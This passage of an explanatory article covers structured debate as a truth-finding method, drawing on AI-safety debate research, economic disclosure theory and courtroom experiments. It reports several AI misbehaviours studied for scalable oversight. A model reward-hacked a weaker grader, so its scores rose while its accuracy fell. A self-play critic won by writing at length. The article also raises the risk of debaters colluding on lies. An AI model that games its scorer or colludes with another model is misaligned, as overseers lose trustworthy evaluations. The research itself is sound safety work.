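# Structured debate as a way to get the truth from unequal or opposed parties

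## What is a structured debate, and in what ways can its participants be unequal?

In a structured debate, two or more parties who want different verdicts on a question argue under fixed rules before a judge, who decides which of them is right. Trials and arbitration hearings work this way, as do several recent schemes for supervising artificial intelligence (AI), in which two AI systems argue and a person or a weaker AI system gives the verdict. Typically the judge cannot settle the question alone, and the parties who know more about it have a reason to mislead.

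A dispute over a cracked garden wall has most of the important features of a structured debate. The wall's builder says that the clay under it shrank in a dry summer and that nobody is at fault. A second contractor, who hopes to get the repair job, says that the builder laid the footing too shallow. The homeowner, who knows nothing about walls, sits down with both of them and listens to their arguments.

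### The parts of a debate

A structured debate has a question (why did the wall crack?) and opposed sides, here two rival answers. A *debater* is a party, human or AI, that argues for one side and gains if the judge decides for it. The *honest debater* is whichever one argues for the true answer, whatever its motives. If the footing really is too shallow, the second contractor is the honest debater, even though he only wants the money. If a leaking drain cracked the wall, neither contractor is the honest debater. Most experiments rule that out by giving the judge one right answer and one wrong one, but in an ordinary dispute the two sides may both be wrong.

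The contractors' interests determine which sides they argue. In most experiments the researchers assign the sides, so one debater has to defend a falsehood. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which proposed debate as a way to train AI, instead lets each debater choose its own answer, and both may choose the same one. In another format the two parties have different roles. The *proposer* offers an answer, and the *critic* assesses or attacks it.

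A structured debate also has rules on turns and evidence. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had people, most of them from New York University's debating team, argue over science-fiction stories that the judge had not read. Both debaters wrote their opening statements at the same time, then everyone took turns. A debater had 750 characters per turn, up to 250 of which could be verbatim quotation from the story, highlighted so the judge knew it was genuine. After each round, the judge chose whether to continue or stop.

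The quotation rule lets debaters select evidence but not forge it. Irving and colleagues give the example of a coin toss, whose result nobody can usefully debate if the coin stays covered forever. The householder also needs evidence that can be checked, such as a photograph of the footing with a tape measure in it.

The last part of a debate's design is the payoffs. In the simplest version, each debater tries to maximise its chance of winning. If *p* is the probability that the judge decides for the builder, the builder's payoff is *p* and his rival's is 1 − *p*. The two always add up to 1, so whatever one side gains, the other loses. Such a game is called *zero-sum* because subtracting a half from each payoff makes the total zero. Michael and colleagues used a finer scale. Their judge ended with a probability for each answer, and each debater scored the base-2 logarithm of the probability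 on its own answer. A judge who finished at 80 to 20 gave the debaters −0.32 and −2.32. This is not exactly zero-sum, since the total varies with the judge's confidence, but a debater can still gain only by moving the judge towards its own answer. The judge scored the logarithm of the probability on the *correct* answer, minus 0.05 for every extra round. Under that rule a judge does best, on average, by reporting what she believes and stopping once she is unlikely to learn enough from another round to offset the deduction.

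So the judge's reward depends on the truth, and the debaters' rewards depend on the verdict. The debaters' interests must also really conflict. If the two contractors have privately agreed to share the repair fee, the householder is watching a staged argument. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) lists the assumption that both sides will really fight as a limitation of simple debate. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters whenever both seem honest, but saw the same danger, because the two could then settle on lies that agree with each other.

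Structured debate is older than AI. Courts have long relied on the parties to present evidence and attack the other side's. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people should hear their opponents, because someone who knows only his own side of a case knows little even of that. He wanted the opposing case to come from people who actually believe it. The AI version dates from the 2018 paper and, according to Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, grew out of Christiano's attempts to break hard questions into easier ones. The paper treats legal argument as a useful analogy because experts in court also explain things to judges and juries who lack their knowledge.

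### Who is unequal to whom

A *strength gap* exists when one debater is more skilled, better resourced or more readily believed than the other. Suppose the second contractor is right but mumbles, while the builder explains things pleasantly, has worked in the village for thirty years and owns a folder of soil surveys. The gap can also be in knowledge, since the builder poured the footing and may know its depth, while his rival has to guess. The 2018 proposal relies on debaters of roughly equal strength, because a much stronger debater may be able to tell lies that the other cannot refute.

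The householder can be at a disadvantage in two ways, which are easy to confuse. Suppose both contractors climbed down a trial pit beside the wall before the rain filled it, and she did not. They have seen evidence that she cannot see, which is an *information gap*. Now suppose she climbed down too and saw the same concrete and clay, but still has no idea whether the concrete is deep enough for that soil. The contractors reason better than she does about the same evidence, which is a *capability gap*. A rough test is to ask whether showing the judge everything would solve the problem. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tried this with AI judges on reading questions. Judges who were given the article did better than judges who heard a debate about it. When the judge lacks only information, it is better to provide that information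 than to hold a debate, if anyone can.

The difference between knowing more and reasoning better matters when interpreting the experiments. In 2018 few AI systems could out-reason people at anything judges could discuss in words, so Irving and colleagues suggested giving the debaters a source that the judge cannot see, using their extra knowledge as a substitute for better reasoning. Several of the best-known positive results, including those from the science-fiction stories, use this setup. They are good evidence about judges who lack a document, but they may not apply to judges who have the document and cannot follow it. Kenton and colleagues ran their study largely because they thought the hidden-text setup was too artificial to settle that question.

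The remaining inequality is in what the three people want, and it would exist even if they were equally clever and equally informed. The builder wants the answer to be clay, the contractor wants it to be the footing, and the householder wants to know what happened to her wall, since the wrong repair will crack again. A surveyor with no stake in the answer would remove this conflict, whereas a debate is meant to use it by giving each interested party a reason to expose the other's false claims.

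### Supervising an AI system by reward

A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a program that has learned to produce text by training on a very large body of it. This training makes the model fluent but not reliable, so developers train it further by reward. The model writes an answer, a person or program scores it, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people rate or compare answers, and usually a second model learns to predict their ratings and supplies the scores. In *reinforcement learning from AI feedback* (RLAIF), another language model does the scoring. For some tasks, an automatic check can replace both, such as comparing a sum with the known result.

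All of these methods teach the model to produce whatever scores well, which leads to good answers only to the extent that the scorer can tell good from bad. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the British government's AI institute, gives the example of a model that writes code for human judges who cannot tell from reading it whether or how it will run. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) lists more general reasons why people's answers go wrong: people have biases, they lack specialist knowledge, and some questions take more computation than a person can manage. This can do harm even if the model does not intend to deceive, because training rewards answers that sound true when raters cannot tell true from false. Irving and Askell point out that a system that has learned only from human judgments might have no notion of truth apart from what people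 say is best.

The problem remains when a machine replaces the human. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on competition-style mathematics and had a weaker model score its answers. As training went on, the scores rose but the share of correct answers fell. This is *reward hacking*, which means raising the reward signal without doing the intended task better. The researchers could detect it because the problems had known answers, which they kept out of the training. Someone training a model to summarise long documents would have seen only the rising scores. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) notes that mechanical checks can fail too, because an incomplete check can accept work that fails at the intended task.

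Researchers use the term *scalable oversight* for the problem of how a weaker supervisor can reliably assess a stronger AI system, and keep doing so as the system improves. Debate is one possible solution. An opponent as capable as the system giving the answer has a reason to point out any flaw in it, so the supervisor doesn't have to find the flaw alone.

Developers can easily create such an opponent by copying the model. In *self-play*, copies of one model take the opposing roles and improve by competing, as programs for chess and Go have done. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues used a single model with two sets of instructions, one for solving the problem and one for criticising the solution. The judge model voted eight times on each exchange, and if six votes went to the solver, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Self-play gives both sides the same underlying ability, but it does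 not give them equal chances of winning. In early runs without a word limit, the critic learned to write at length, which the judge favoured, and it soon won almost every exchange.

### What to compare a debate with

If the householder listens to both contractors and reaches the right verdict, the debate may not be the reason. She might have guessed right from the look of the crack. *Direct answering* tests for this by having the judge decide without hearing any argument. Or either contractor alone might have been enough, provided she asked him good questions. *Consultancy* tests for this by having a single party argue for one answer unopposed.

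Michael and colleagues devised consultancy as a deliberately harsh version of human-feedback training. The consultant defends either the right or the wrong answer, chosen at random, and the judge doesn't know which. The consultant gets twice a debater's character allowance, so that the judge can read as much per round as in a debate. With human debaters, judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that someone deciding whether to believe a chatbot is in a similar position to the judge in a consultancy. However, the answer a chatbot defends is not normally chosen at random.

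Leaving out either comparison can mislead badly. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used AI debaters and the same sort of hidden stories, and reported these accuracies:

| What the judge had | AI judges | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only (direct answering) | 48% | 60% |
| One consultant | 54% | 78% |
| Two debaters | 76% | 88% |

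Human judges scored 28 points higher with debate than when answering directly, but a lone consultant that lied half the time raised their scores by 18 points over the same baseline. The consultant raised AI judges' scores by only 6 points, so most of their gain from debate came from adding an opponent.

Comparing debate only with consultancy can make debate look better than it is. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy on every type of task they tried. But on tasks where the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer directly. On those tasks, some of debate's apparent success came from consultancy making judges less accurate. The researchers call consultancy a weak baseline because a judge who believes every consultant will score exactly 50%.

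A fairer variant is *open consultancy*, in which the consultant argues for the answer it would itself give, but accuracy scores can also mislead here. On the reading tasks in the same study, the consultant's own choice was right 88% of the time, so a judge who believed everything would score 88% without catching any errors. The AI judges were about equally convinced by the consultant's right and wrong choices. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) uses open consultancy as its main baseline but also tracks how often the judge endorses a wrong answer. That is the more harmful error in training, because it teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable.

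Researchers can also test the same judge before and after a debate. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recorded people's answers on unfamiliar science and technology topics and then showed them a debate. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, an improvement that the final score alone would not show.

### "Multi-agent debate" is something else

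Other research uses the word "debate" for a different procedure, called *multi-agent debate*. Several language models answer a question, read one another's answers, revise their own over a few rounds and then typically take a majority vote. There is no separate judge, and no model gains from another's defeat.

That method performs rather poorly in fair comparisons. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) found in *Debate or Vote* that voting alone accounted for most of the gains on seven benchmarks. In their mathematical model, discussion does not change the agents' average belief in the right answer. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) compares three rounds of discussion among three models with a vote over nine independent answers. Discussion beat a single model on most tasks, but it never beat the vote, and it processed 3.4 times as much text. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), one small model scored 66.7%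 on a hard general-knowledge test when it revised its answers alone, and 60.7% when copies of it conferred. These results concern pooling opinions among models with no stake in the outcome. They are not evidence for or against debate before a judge, which is supposed to work because the debaters have opposed payoffs.

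## When do opposed interests bring out the truth?

Since about 1980, economists have studied whether people with a stake in a decision will inform the judge who makes it. In most of their models, the parties have more information than the judge rather than greater ability. Whether the judge learns the truth depends mainly on what the parties can prove and what she infers from their silence.

### Evidence that a seller can hide but not fake

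The simplest case has one interested party and no opponent. A dealer is selling a used van to a buyer, who acts as the judge. Both know that a van of this type is equally likely to be worth £1,000, £2,000, £3,000 or £4,000. The dealer has an inspection certificate that gives the true value. He can show it or withhold it, but he can't forge it. The buyer will pay whatever she expects the van to be worth.

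If no dealer showed a certificate, the buyer would pay the average, £2,500. A dealer with a £4,000 van would gain £1,500 by showing his, so he shows it. The buyer now knows that a silent dealer doesn't have a £4,000 van, and the average value of a silent dealer's van falls to £2,000. At that price the £3,000 dealer does better by showing his certificate, which brings the average down to £1,500, and then the £2,000 dealer shows his too. Only the £1,000 van is left, and the buyer can infer its value from its dealer's silence as well as from a certificate. Economists call this process *unravelling*.

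Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a general version. A salesman has any number of facts about a product and may report them as vaguely as he likes, so long as he says nothing false. The buyer always acts in her own interest on what she hears. An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which nobody gains by changing only their own. In every equilibrium of this game, the salesman discloses everything that matters to the buyer's decision. He can always lay out all his facts, so her estimate is never lower than those facts justify. But a rational buyer's estimates are right on average, and since none is too low, none can be too high.

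In this equilibrium, the buyer assumes that anything the salesman withholds is as bad as it could be, an attitude Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism". Her skepticism gets the truth out of him even though he has every reason to mislead her, and nobody has to argue against him. However, she needs to know that he has a certificate, what it might have said, and which way he wants her to err. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) concluded that competition between parties may be unnecessary when the judge is this sophisticated and well informed.

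### How a rival protects a naive judge

Now suppose the buyer is trusting. When nobody mentions a certificate, she assumes the van is average and offers £2,500. Dealers with £1,000 and £2,000 vans say nothing and accept.

Suppose a rival dealer also has a copy of the certificate and wants the buyer to value the van as low as possible. If she believes the van is worth £2,500, the rival will show her the certificate if the true value is £1,000, and the seller will show it if the true value is £4,000. Whenever her estimate is wrong, one of the two men gains by correcting it, so she can only finish at the true value, and she doesn't have to think about anyone's motives to get there.

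This is the basic economic argument for letting opponents argue before a judge. Milgrom and Roberts found that when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or even remove the judge's need for prior knowledge and strategic sophistication. But competition is usually not enough when the judge is naive or badly informed. The van example works because of three assumptions that real disputes often violate: nobody can fake the certificate, both dealers know what it says, and every fact helps someone who can show it.

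### If the parties can lie

Without certificates, the seller would call the van excellent and his rival would call it a wreck whatever its condition, so the buyer would learn nothing. When two fully opposed debaters can claim anything without evidence or penalty, they have the same available moves and the same payoffs in every case, so their chances of winning can't depend on who is right. In *Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2001), the verdict each debater wants likewise doesn't depend on the facts, and the truth affects the outcome only by determining which arguments each can make.

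Unverifiable talk can still be informative if the speaker's interests partly match the listener's. Crawford and Sobel worked out how informative it can be in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). Suppose a wall repair will cost anything up to £10,000, with every figure equally likely, and only a surveyor knows the figure. The householder wants to budget exactly the right amount. The surveyor wants her to budget £1,000 more than the repair will cost, and he is less satisfied the further her budget is from that amount in either direction. She can't rely on a precise figure from him, because he would add £1,000.

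The surveyor can credibly tell her whether the cost is below or above £3,000, and she then budgets the middle of that range, £1,500 or £6,500. He wants her to budget £1,000 more than the true cost, so if the cost is exactly £3,000, he wants a budget of £4,000, which is equally far from both. If the cost is lower he prefers the lower budget, and if it is higher he prefers the higher one, so he has no reason to lie about the range. With this bias, he cannot credibly distinguish more than two ranges. If he wanted her to budget at least £2,500 more than the true cost, he could tell her nothing that she should believe. When two debaters want opposite verdicts whatever the facts, their interests overlap even less with the judge's.

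In many disputes, a party may be unable to prove what happened but able to prove that his opponent's account is false. Lipman and Seppi studied this situation in 1995 and found, in Glazer and Rubinstein's summary, that a little provability is enough for an equilibrium in which the judge believes one party unless the other refutes the claim. In the van example, the seller might state a value without proof. The rival has no certificate, but he has a repair bill that no £4,000 van would have. The bill leaves open whether the van is worth £1,000 or £3,000, but it stops the seller from claiming £4,000, provided that the buyer punishes a refuted claim by assuming the worst. If the rival has such evidence against every exaggeration that would tempt the seller, the seller does best to state the true value, and the rival never has to produce the evidence.

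Parties may also be able to falsify evidence at a cost. Vaccari (2023) points out that a judge can rely on two informed opponents when misreporting is prohibitively expensive, but that in many situations the cost is reasonable. Emons and Fluet (2009), in *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony*, modelled a lawsuit of this sort in which the plaintiff and the defendant both know the damages owed. Testifying has a fixed cost, and distorting the truth costs extra, at a rate that rises with the distortion. Emons and Fluet give the example of expert witnesses who charge more the more they distort.

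Suppose the average award in such cases is 10 (in thousands of pounds) and testifying has a fixed cost of 2. In their solution, if the true figure is between 8 and 12, neither side testifies, because changing the judge's award isn't worth the expense, and she awards 10. If the true figure is 15, only the plaintiff testifies, and he claims about 15.98. The judge can work out how much he is exaggerating, so she awards 15. The two parties never both testify. A court can therefore reach accurate verdicts from testimony that everyone knows is inflated, but the parties spend money inflating it, and plaintiffs whose true figure is close to the average are simply awarded the average.

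Emons and Fluet compared this *adversarial* procedure, in which the parties decide what to present, with an *inquisitorial* one, in which the judge decides whom to hear. The inquisitorial procedure does better if the judge cares very little about errors, because she can save everyone the cost of testifying by hearing nobody. It also does better if she cares a great deal, because she can insist on testimony. The adversarial procedure can do better in between, particularly when testifying is expensive.

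### If the parties may not know

Unravelling depends on the buyer knowing that the dealer has a certificate. Suppose that half of the dealers never had their vans inspected. A silent dealer may be hiding a certificate or may not have one, so dealers with certificates for £1,000 or £2,000 can pass for uninspected ones. A buyer who reasons perfectly will pay a silent dealer about £2,170. Dealers with certificates for £3,000 or £4,000 still show them, but the unravelling stops there. Milgrom recognised that he had assumed a lot, in effect that the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." He suggested dropping this assumption by making the number of facts uncertain, and left that work to others.

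When a party offers no proof and the reason is unclear, a judge can still learn something if she knows which party should have had proof. This inference is central to *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (Shin, 1998), which compares an arbitrator who investigates for himself with one who listens to the two parties. Shin assumed that the investigating arbitrator is, on average, as well informed as the parties, but still found the adversarial procedure strictly better because it lets the arbitrator allocate the burden of proof.

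In a simplified case, a claimant and a defendant are equally likely to be right. The claimant has proof in 80% of the cases where he is right, and the defendant in 40% of the cases where he is. A neutral investigator finds proof 60% of the time, whoever is right. Finding nothing tells him nothing about who is right, because it is equally likely either way. He therefore has to guess in 40% of cases and is wrong in half of those, so his error rate is 20%.

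A judge who hears the parties can instead tell the claimant that he loses unless he proves his case. She is then wrong only when the claimant is right but lacks proof. The claimant is right in half the cases and lacks proof in 20% of those, so she is wrong in 10% of all cases. She makes half as many mistakes as the investigator because a party's failure to produce proof is itself evidence.

In this simplified version, the advantage disappears if each party has a 60% chance of holding proof, since silence then favors neither party. Oddly, the judge therefore benefits when knowledge is *unevenly* spread between the parties. But she has to know who is better informed, and the rule is hard on an honest claimant who has lost his receipts.

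### Who will go and look for evidence?

In the models so far, the parties either have evidence or don't. In practice somebody usually has to find it, and *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) argues that partisans can be easier to motivate than a neutral investigator. It assumes that an employer can see her own final decision more easily than she can see how well someone searched, so she has to pay her investigators according to the decision.

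Imagine a town council that is deciding whether to widen a road, close it, or leave it alone. There might be evidence for widening, for closing, for both, or for neither. If the council sees both kinds of evidence or neither, it should leave the road alone. Looking for either kind takes a week and succeeds half the time.

Suppose the council hires one neutral investigator for both searches. If it pays him when the road is left alone, he can earn the money without searching. If it pays him when the road is changed at all, one week's search gives him a 50% chance of payment. A second week leaves that chance at 50%, because he is then paid only if he has found exactly one of the two kinds of evidence. If he finds both, they cancel out, and he has a reason to hide one.

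The council can instead hire two advocates and pay one only if the council widens the road and the other only if it closes the road. An advocate who searches gets paid when he finds evidence and his opponent doesn't, which happens 25% of the time, and an advocate who doesn't search gets nothing. A bonus of more than four times the cost of a week's work is therefore enough to make both search, and the council sees whatever evidence there is on either side.

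This argument holds even if the advocates aren't fair-minded. The one who wants a wider road may hide any evidence he finds for closing it, and the council relies on his opponent to look in the same places. If the opponent can't do the week's work, the council loses that protection.

### Facts that help nobody in the room

The third assumption, that every fact helps someone who can show it, can fail. In the dispute over the cracked garden wall, the builder blamed the clay and the second contractor blamed the footing. Suppose that both of them noticed water seeping from a drain. Neither will mention it, because a verdict against the drain helps neither of them. Their interests conflict over whether to blame the clay or the footing, but they both want to keep the drain out of the debate.

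The economists Gentzkow and Kamenica describe Milgrom and Roberts's result in general terms as requiring that, whatever the truth is, some party wants it known. A plumber looking for work would have met this requirement. Without one, the householder could still ask each contractor to rule out other causes and treat evasion as a bad sign. Milgrom and Roberts found that outside the favourable cases, only competition combined with this kind of sophisticated scepticism is enough to bring out the truth.

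A party may also keep a helpful fact to himself because presenting it is expensive. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that when disclosing evidence is costly, an additional informed party can leave the judge worse off. A party with good news thinks the judge currently underrates his case. If somebody else is likely to inform her, he expects that information to bring her closer to his view anyway, so he gains less by paying to speak. As a result, each party leaves the expense to the others. When hiding or falsifying evidence costs money instead, the effect can reverse, and each party's openness encourages the others to be more open.

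### If the judge can hear only two arguments

A judge may not have time to hear all the evidence, even when it is honest and the parties are fully informed. Milgrom considered a buyer who can take in only a few facts from a salesman. In one equilibrium, the salesman shows his best facts, and the buyer assumes that every fact left out is no better than the worst one shown. Glazer and Rubinstein asked what happens with two debaters and a judge who can choose the rules.

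Their question has five aspects. Each aspect supports one side or the other, all five count equally, and the side with at least three is right. Both debaters know all five. A debater may show the judge an aspect that supports him, but he can't lie and can't show one that supports his opponent. There are 32 possible cases. If the judge had time for three arguments, she could ask one debater to show three aspects, rule against him if he failed, and never make a mistake. She has time for only two, so some mistakes are unavoidable:

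| Procedure | Wrong verdicts in 32 cases |
|---|---|
| One speaker, who wins by showing any two aspects | 10 |
| One speaker, under the best rule | 4 |
| Both debaters show one aspect at the same time, under the best rule | 5 |
| One debater shows an aspect and the other replies, under the best rule | 3 |

With a single speaker, the obvious rule is to accept any two aspects, but a speaker with exactly two then wins in all ten possible cases. The best rule accepts two aspects only if both come from the group 1, 2 and 3, or if they are 4 and 5. A speaker with three aspects always has two in the same group, so he never loses unfairly. A speaker with only two has them in the same group, and so wins wrongly, in four of the ten cases.

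Hearing both debaters at once is slightly worse than this, so adding an opponent doesn't help if he has to speak without knowing the other's argument. Under one of the best rules for that procedure, there are ten cases in which neither debater can guarantee a win. Each debater wins half the time in those cases, which produces five wrong verdicts on average.

The best procedure lets the second debater reply, but accepts only certain replies:

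| If the first debater shows aspect | the second wins only by showing |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 or 5 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 or 5 |
| 5 | 1 or 4 |

The judge still goes wrong in three cases. The first debater wins unfairly when he has only aspects 1 and 2, or only 3 and 4, and he loses unfairly when he has 1, 3 and 5.

Aspect 2 counts as an answer to aspect 1 and aspect 3 does not, even though all the aspects are equally weighty and independent of each other. The rule works because the second debater knows which reply would win and would give it if he could. When he answers aspect 1 with aspect 3, he reveals that aspect 2 favours the first debater. The judge has seen one aspect for each side but now knows of two that favour the first debater, who needs only one of the remaining two and so has a 75% chance of being right. If the second debater does show aspect 2, the chance that the first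 is right drops to 20%, because the judge can also infer that the first debater had no better opening.

The force of a counterargument therefore depends on the argument it answers. The first debater wins if he opens with aspect 1 and the reply is aspect 3, and he also wins if the two are swapped. Neither aspect is stronger than the other, and Glazer and Rubinstein proved that every optimal rule contains some pair like this.

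They suspected that people already argue this way. They asked students at Tel Aviv University to imagine a debate on whether education was improving in the world's capitals. The opponent had shown that it got worse in Bangkok, and the student had time to cite only one city where it got better. Of 38 students, 50% chose Manila; the other options were Mexico City, Cairo and Brussels. When the opponent's city was Amsterdam, 78% of 62 students chose Brussels. Someone who answers Bangkok with Brussels seems to concede that education did not improve in Manila.

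Glazer and Rubinstein themselves call these questionnaires informal, and the habit the answers suggest isn't an especially good rule. If the judge requires debaters to answer a Far Eastern city with another Far Eastern city, and a city from elsewhere with another from elsewhere, she makes seven mistakes, more than she would make with a single speaker under the best rule. The model explains why a conspicuously missing reply should count against a debater, but it doesn't show that ordinary rules of argument use such omissions well.

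Glazer and Rubinstein also mention a procedure under which the judge makes no mistakes. The first debater names three aspects that he says support him, without showing evidence for any of them. The second debater wins if he can show that one of the three supports his own side instead. If the first debater is right, he can name three aspects that do support him and win. If he is wrong, he has to include a false one, and his opponent will expose it. The judge checks at most one piece of evidence. Glazer and Rubinstein set this procedure aside because they wanted to study how arguments answer each other, but it would suit a busy judge much better than the ones they analysed. It depends on the same power to refute that Lipman and Seppi studied.

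### What the judge needs

Strict conditions must hold for opposed interests to bring out the truth when the judge takes evidence at face value. She must be able to check and understand each relevant fact once she sees it, and have time to consider them all. For every mistake she might make, at least one party must have the evidence that corrects it and benefit on balance from showing it. If all this holds, she need not know anything about the parties' motives.

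A more sophisticated judge needs less from the parties, but she has to know more about them. She can do without an opponent if she knows what evidence the speaker holds and which verdict he wants. She can accept unproved claims if she knows that the opponent could refute a false one. She can count a party's silence against him if she knows that he should have had proof. If she is wrong about any of this, her scepticism will lead her to punish an honest party who had no evidence to show.

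Even then, the truth is only one possible outcome. Milgrom's sales model has another equilibrium in which the buyer ignores whatever she hears and the salesman, knowing this, tells her nothing useful. He excluded it by assuming that a buyer wouldn't ignore precise information. Glazer and Rubinstein's game with a reply has a rather natural equilibrium in which each debater shows the first suitable aspect on the list, and the judge makes seven mistakes instead of three. The theorems assume that people anticipate each other's reasoning correctly. Economists have used laboratory experiments to find out how far real judges and parties do so.

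## Do adversarial procedures find facts better than neutral inquiry?

Court records can't settle this question, because there is usually no independent account of what happened to check the verdicts against. Since the early 1970s, researchers have staged small disputes in which they control the evidence. Most of these experiments isolate one part of a case, such as the search for evidence or the verdict, and no single experiment compares the adversarial and neutral systems as a whole.

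### Advocates with weak cases search harder

Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973), in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, had 104 first-year law students act as lawyers in a criminal case. After a quarrel in a tavern, one man had knocked another to the floor, and the man he knocked down had stabbed him with a piece of glass. The only issue was whether the stabbing was lawful self-defence. Each student bought facts about the case with points, at a price that rose with every purchase, and believed that unspent points would increase their pay. The student then chose which facts to pass on to the judge.

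Half of the students were advocates, whose pay supposedly depended partly on a favourable verdict. The others were told to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision. The researchers also controlled whether 25%, 50% or 75% of the facts a student bought favoured that student's side.

When only a quarter of the facts were favourable, advocates bought about 26 facts on average and neutral lawyers about 20. The difference was not statistically reliable when the evidence was balanced or favourable, but each combination of conditions had only eight or ten students, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

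These results only partly support Dewatripont and Tirole's argument that partisans are easier to motivate than a neutral investigator. The neutral students would have kept the most points by buying nothing, but they bought about as many facts as the advocates did. Conscientiousness seems to have been enough to motivate them in a short exercise with an experimenter present, but it may not be enough for an overworked official.

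The two groups differed much more in what they passed on. Advocates held back nearly everything that hurt their client, while neutral lawyers handed over almost the same mix of facts they had found. Lind and colleagues then matched the students in pairs to see what a judge would have received. The table gives approximate percentages of facts for and against the first lawyer's side. For the two matched pairings, the researchers tested uneven evidence in only one direction, so the last row mirrors the first in those columns.

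| Facts found | Two neutral lawyers | An advocate, then a neutral lawyer | Two advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25–75 | 25–75 | 33–67 | 36–64 |
| 50–50 | 50–50 | 60–40 | 50–50 |
| 75–25 | 75–25 | 88–12 | 64–36 |

The middle row shows that a single advocate turned balanced evidence into a 60–40 record, and that adding an opposing advocate removed the distortion. But when the evidence was uneven, two advocates made the weaker side look stronger than it was.

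Simple arithmetic explains most of this. When facing another advocate, students with a weak case bought 27.5 facts on average, about 7 of them favourable. Students with a strong case bought 17, about 13 of them favourable. If each side shows the judge only its favourable facts, the weaker side supplies about 7 of the 20, or 35%. Pairs of advocates didn't give the judge more facts overall. They presented 18 or 19 different facts and neutral pairs presented about 20, but the difference was not reliable.

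Lind and colleagues suggested that this tilt could protect a party whose search had been unlucky, but they also recognised the drawback that a party with a really strong case can't show its full strength. The tilt makes the evidence look more evenly balanced whether or not the facts are. A judge who knew about it could make allowances, as the judge in Emons and Fluet's model does for exaggerated claims, but no judge gave a verdict in this experiment. Theory doesn't settle which procedure is better either. *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) compared a record made of each side's most favourable evidence with an average of all the evidence, and found that neither is always better.

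### A judge who expects guilt

The same three researchers had used the tavern case a year earlier to study biased judges. They led half the student judges to expect that the defendant was guilty, then gave all of them 25 facts that favoured him and 25 that counted against him. In the adversarial version, one speaker read out the damaging facts and another the favourable ones. In the other version, a single speaker read out all 50. Judges without the expectation decided similarly in both versions, but those who expected guilt found the defendant guilty more often after hearing one speaker than after hearing two.

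This looks like evidence that an opponent helps a judge resist her own prejudice. The legal scholar Damaska, in *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision* (1975), accepted the result but denied that it compared the two systems. In the European courts he had in mind, the judge questions witnesses herself. The student judges only listened in both versions, and they heard settled facts rather than witnesses they might disbelieve. The case also had no right answer, so the experiment could not show that the judges who followed their bias were wrong.

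Damaska proposed a better test. Researchers would film a staged incident, list everything a viewer could observe, and have people who had watched the film testify about it. Lawyers would question the witnesses in half the trials, and the judge would question them in the rest. Each judge would then submit a list of findings, which the researchers could compare with the film.

He expected problems with both procedures. A judge who has read the file in order to ask sensible questions will already have a theory, and may listen more readily to answers that fit it. A witness prepared by a lawyer may fill gaps in memory with what the lawyer seems to want. Two later experiments, with 52 and 51 witnesses, tested the second problem. The witnesses saw a fight on film, talked to either a partisan or a neutral lawyer, and testified a week later. Those who had talked to a partisan lawyer tended to slant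 their testimony in favour of that lawyer's client, and the slant affected people who heard the testimony without having seen the fight. But the effect depended on the lawyer's personality, and partisan lawyers who scored low on a measure of manipulativeness often got testimony that hurt their own clients.

### Who knows what to ask?

In 2000, Block, Parker, Vyborna and Dusek published an experiment in which the judge could run the inquiry. One party deserved to win, and the other, "Mr. Wrong", knew a hidden fact that would discredit him. In the adversarial procedure, the two parties controlled the questioning and the judge stayed passive until she decided. In the inquisitorial procedure, she controlled the questioning and the parties were only witnesses.

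When only Mr. Wrong knew about the damaging fact, the inquisitorial procedure revealed more and led to more accurate decisions. When his opponent, Mr. Right, had a clue about that fact, the adversarial procedure did better in both respects.

The cracked garden wall example shows how a clue might reverse the result. Suppose the builder has a delivery note proving that he bought only half the concrete he needed. He will admit this if asked about the delivery, but he won't volunteer it. There are twelve subjects to ask about and time for six questions. If the householder asks about six different subjects, she has a 50% chance of asking about the delivery. If the builder and his rival get three questions each, the builder wastes his, and the rival has only a 25% chance.

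Now suppose the rival remembers seeing a half-empty concrete lorry outside the house. He asks about the delivery at once, so he always uncovers the note. The householder doesn't know about the lorry, so her chance of uncovering it is still 50%. Party control wastes questions when the opponent knows no more than the judge, but it is valuable when he knows what to ask about.

The householder could do as well herself if she first asked the rival what he would like to know. Actual inquisitorial courts do something similar. As Damaska describes, the parties may ask their own questions once the judge has finished. The sharp reversal therefore depends partly on not mixing the two procedures. The clue should also matter in less formal disputes, since an opponent who has no idea what the other side is hiding can't direct his questions at it.

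### When the decisive fact stays hidden

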